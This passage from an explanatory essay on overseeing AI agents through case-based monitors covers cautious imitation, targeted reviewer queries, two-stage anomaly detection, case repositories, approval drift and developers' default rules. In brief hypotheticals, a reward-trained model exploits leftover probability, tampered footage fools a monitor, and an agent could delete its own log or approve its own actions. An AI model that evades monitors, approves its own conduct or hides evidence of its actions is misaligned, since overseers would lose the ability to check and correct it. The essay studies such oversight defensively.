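Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted person. The remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks for help. In the invented example below, a thief has entered the vault for the first time, and three equally plausible models disagree about what a trusted guard would do.

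| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ordinary imitator (average) | Cautious imitator (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a shutter | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sound the alarm | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Replay old footage | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | | 0.3 |

If Model A is correct, the guard would never replay old footage. The ordinary imitator still assigns a 10% probability to replaying it, which a model trained for reward could exploit, while the cautious imitator assigns it zero probability.

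The cautious imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which proved that events very unlikely when the person is in control remain unlikely when the imitator is. In theory, the imitator also asks the person for help less and less often. Nobody has found a practical way to build it for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping a model close to human conduct may limit how far it can surpass people.

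### Asking only about the facts that matter

Some facts about a new case may be unknown or have several possible values (Odekerken, 2023). Reviewers can save time if a monitor requests one missing fact from them instead of a full judgement. *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) develops a way to do this with Horty's result model, in the practical setting of a tool that helps Dutch police identify fraudulent web shops.

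Suppose the file agent's reviewers have approved deleting 200 files on a fairly explicit instruction and forbidden deleting 1,000 on a vague one. The agent now wants to delete 50 files, but the log does not show how explicit the instruction was. The method checks the case in three steps:

1. **Justification.** Does the case base already force an outcome? It forces approval if the instruction was at least fairly explicit, but nothing if it was vague.
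2. **Stability.** Would the result be the same whatever the missing fact turned out to be? Here it would not.
3. **Relevance.** Which possibilities would someone have to exclude to settle the matter? Only a vague instruction, so the monitor asks the reviewer about that.

In *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support*, Odekerken, Bex and Prakken add a check on the reviewer's ruling. If she tried to forbid the deletion no matter how explicit the instruction was, she would contradict the earlier approval of 200 files. The monitor could warn her before the conflict entered the case base. She could then change her mind or openly overrule the earlier approval.

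These checks work only on facts that someone has chosen to record, so they would not reveal that one of the 50 files was the agent's own log. Odekerken and Bex's *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* partly addresses this by letting the analyst correct the factors behind a decision and add new ones, but the analyst still has to notice that something is missing.

### Keeping options open while a slower model decides

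Some decisions cannot wait for a person. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor for drones and other robots that detects novelty quickly and assesses its importance more slowly.

A small language model converts a description of what the robot sees into a list of numbers, and the monitor compares this list with stored ones from trouble-free operation. The conversion takes about 0.03 seconds. If the scene is unusual enough, a larger language model assesses whether it is dangerous and which fallback to use, such as landing in a field. While the larger model runs, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every available fallback. A drone generally does this by slowing down.

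The researchers tested the larger model on written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi. GPT-4 intervened in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned in writing, and in 65% and 6% when it did not. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the larger model chose. A planner that ignored the time needed for the decision succeeded in 23% of them, and one that planned a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

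Those success rates show that the drone could carry out the decision, but not that the decision was right. The simulation also allowed only 1.5 seconds for the decision, while in timing tests GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds when it reasoned in writing. A drone that has to keep its options open for 19 seconds may have to fly very slowly.

This design greatly reduces false alarms about harmless novelty. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the monitor raised 9 correct alarms and about 1,490 false ones. A second stage as accurate as GPT-4 was on the air taxi scenes would leave about 8 correct alarms and 149 false ones. In the vault example, though, tampering would fool a second model that saw only the camera footage as easily as it would fool a person.

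### Who may add a case?

Whoever approves cases decides what the monitor will later treat as normal. The monitored model should therefore not be able to approve its own behaviour, and a second model's verdict should remain provisional until a person confirms it. Plaut and colleagues build a similar rule into their algorithm, which compares new situations only with those where the mentor gave an answer.

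In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues describe the University of Washington project that Caputo compared with Sunstein's approach. For their trial on legal advice, they collected 33 starting cases, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and which facts mattered.

One case came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells users' data and runs advertisements. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any users were children and whether the advertisers collected data too. GPT-4 then wrote variations in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data separately, or share data with the company.

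In the proposed final stage, members of the public see five possible responses to each case, ranging from a refusal to a detailed answer, and rate how appropriate and how harmful each one is. They can also rewrite cases that make no sense. Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a poor precedent if it is ambiguous or if people have no firm view about it. The researchers had not yet decided how to tell when a case has enough judgements.

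Overseers of the file agent could use the same method to vary the number of files, the instruction and whether a backup exists. This would fill many gaps before the agent reached them. Public judgement seems less suitable for technical questions, such as whether a deletion would break a program. For those questions, the experts should probably decide the cases as well as choose the dimensions.

### Drift and retirement

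A monitor that approves by similarity can drift through a chain of small steps, as with the vault's door closures. Approving only a fortiori prevents this, because the automatic approvals the monitor stores never widen what it will approve.

People can still cause drift. Suppose reviewers have approved the deletion of 200 files, and the agent then asks to delete 220 on the same kind of instruction. The result model leaves this undecided, but a reviewer may think 20 more files hardly matter. If reviewers keep approving 10% increases, the limit will pass 5,000 files after 34 of them. Showing reviewers the original case along with the latest one would make the total increase easier to notice.

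A mistaken approval may be the only support for thousands of later decisions if it is a landmark, meaning that no other case forces the same outcome. The monitor should therefore record which cases supported each decision, and keep decisions that people made separate from those it derived.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approved the deletion of 5,000 files on a vague instruction, and the monitor then allowed two more deletions, one of 1,000 files on a vague instruction and one of 50 files on a very explicit instruction. When overseers withdraw the mistaken approval, the 1,000-file deletion has no support left, so someone should check what the agent deleted. The approval of 200 files still supports the 50-file deletion. Overseers should keep the withdrawn case on record, with the reason, so that nobody approves it again by accident. If developers also trained the agent on that case, withdrawing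 it will not remove what the agent learned.

### Developers' written defaults

AI companies also give their models general instructions for situations that no specific guidance covers. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should interpret unclear passages in the way that makes the whole document most coherent, much as Dworkin wanted judges to interpret the law. Claude may reach unconventional conclusions when it discusses ethics, but it should keep a very strong default towards acting in conventional, expected ways. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with values most people share, it should suspect the reasoning. When it has doubts about a task, it should generally raise them or decline rather than take drastic action on its own.

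The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec emphasize permission more than convention. A model acting as an agent should stay within the scope its user has agreed to and take care to avoid unexpected side effects. If two of the document's highest-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

Both defaults are sensible when waiting does little harm, as with most file deletions. They are harder to apply at the vault, where doing nothing lets the thief leave with the diamond. The overseers could prepare by approving a purpose and some limits in advance, so that a new defence has a precedent the first time the AI uses it. For example, they could let the AI use any combination of doors and shutters during a break-in, as long as it traps nobody in a dangerous place, leaves the cameras alone and calls a guard at once.
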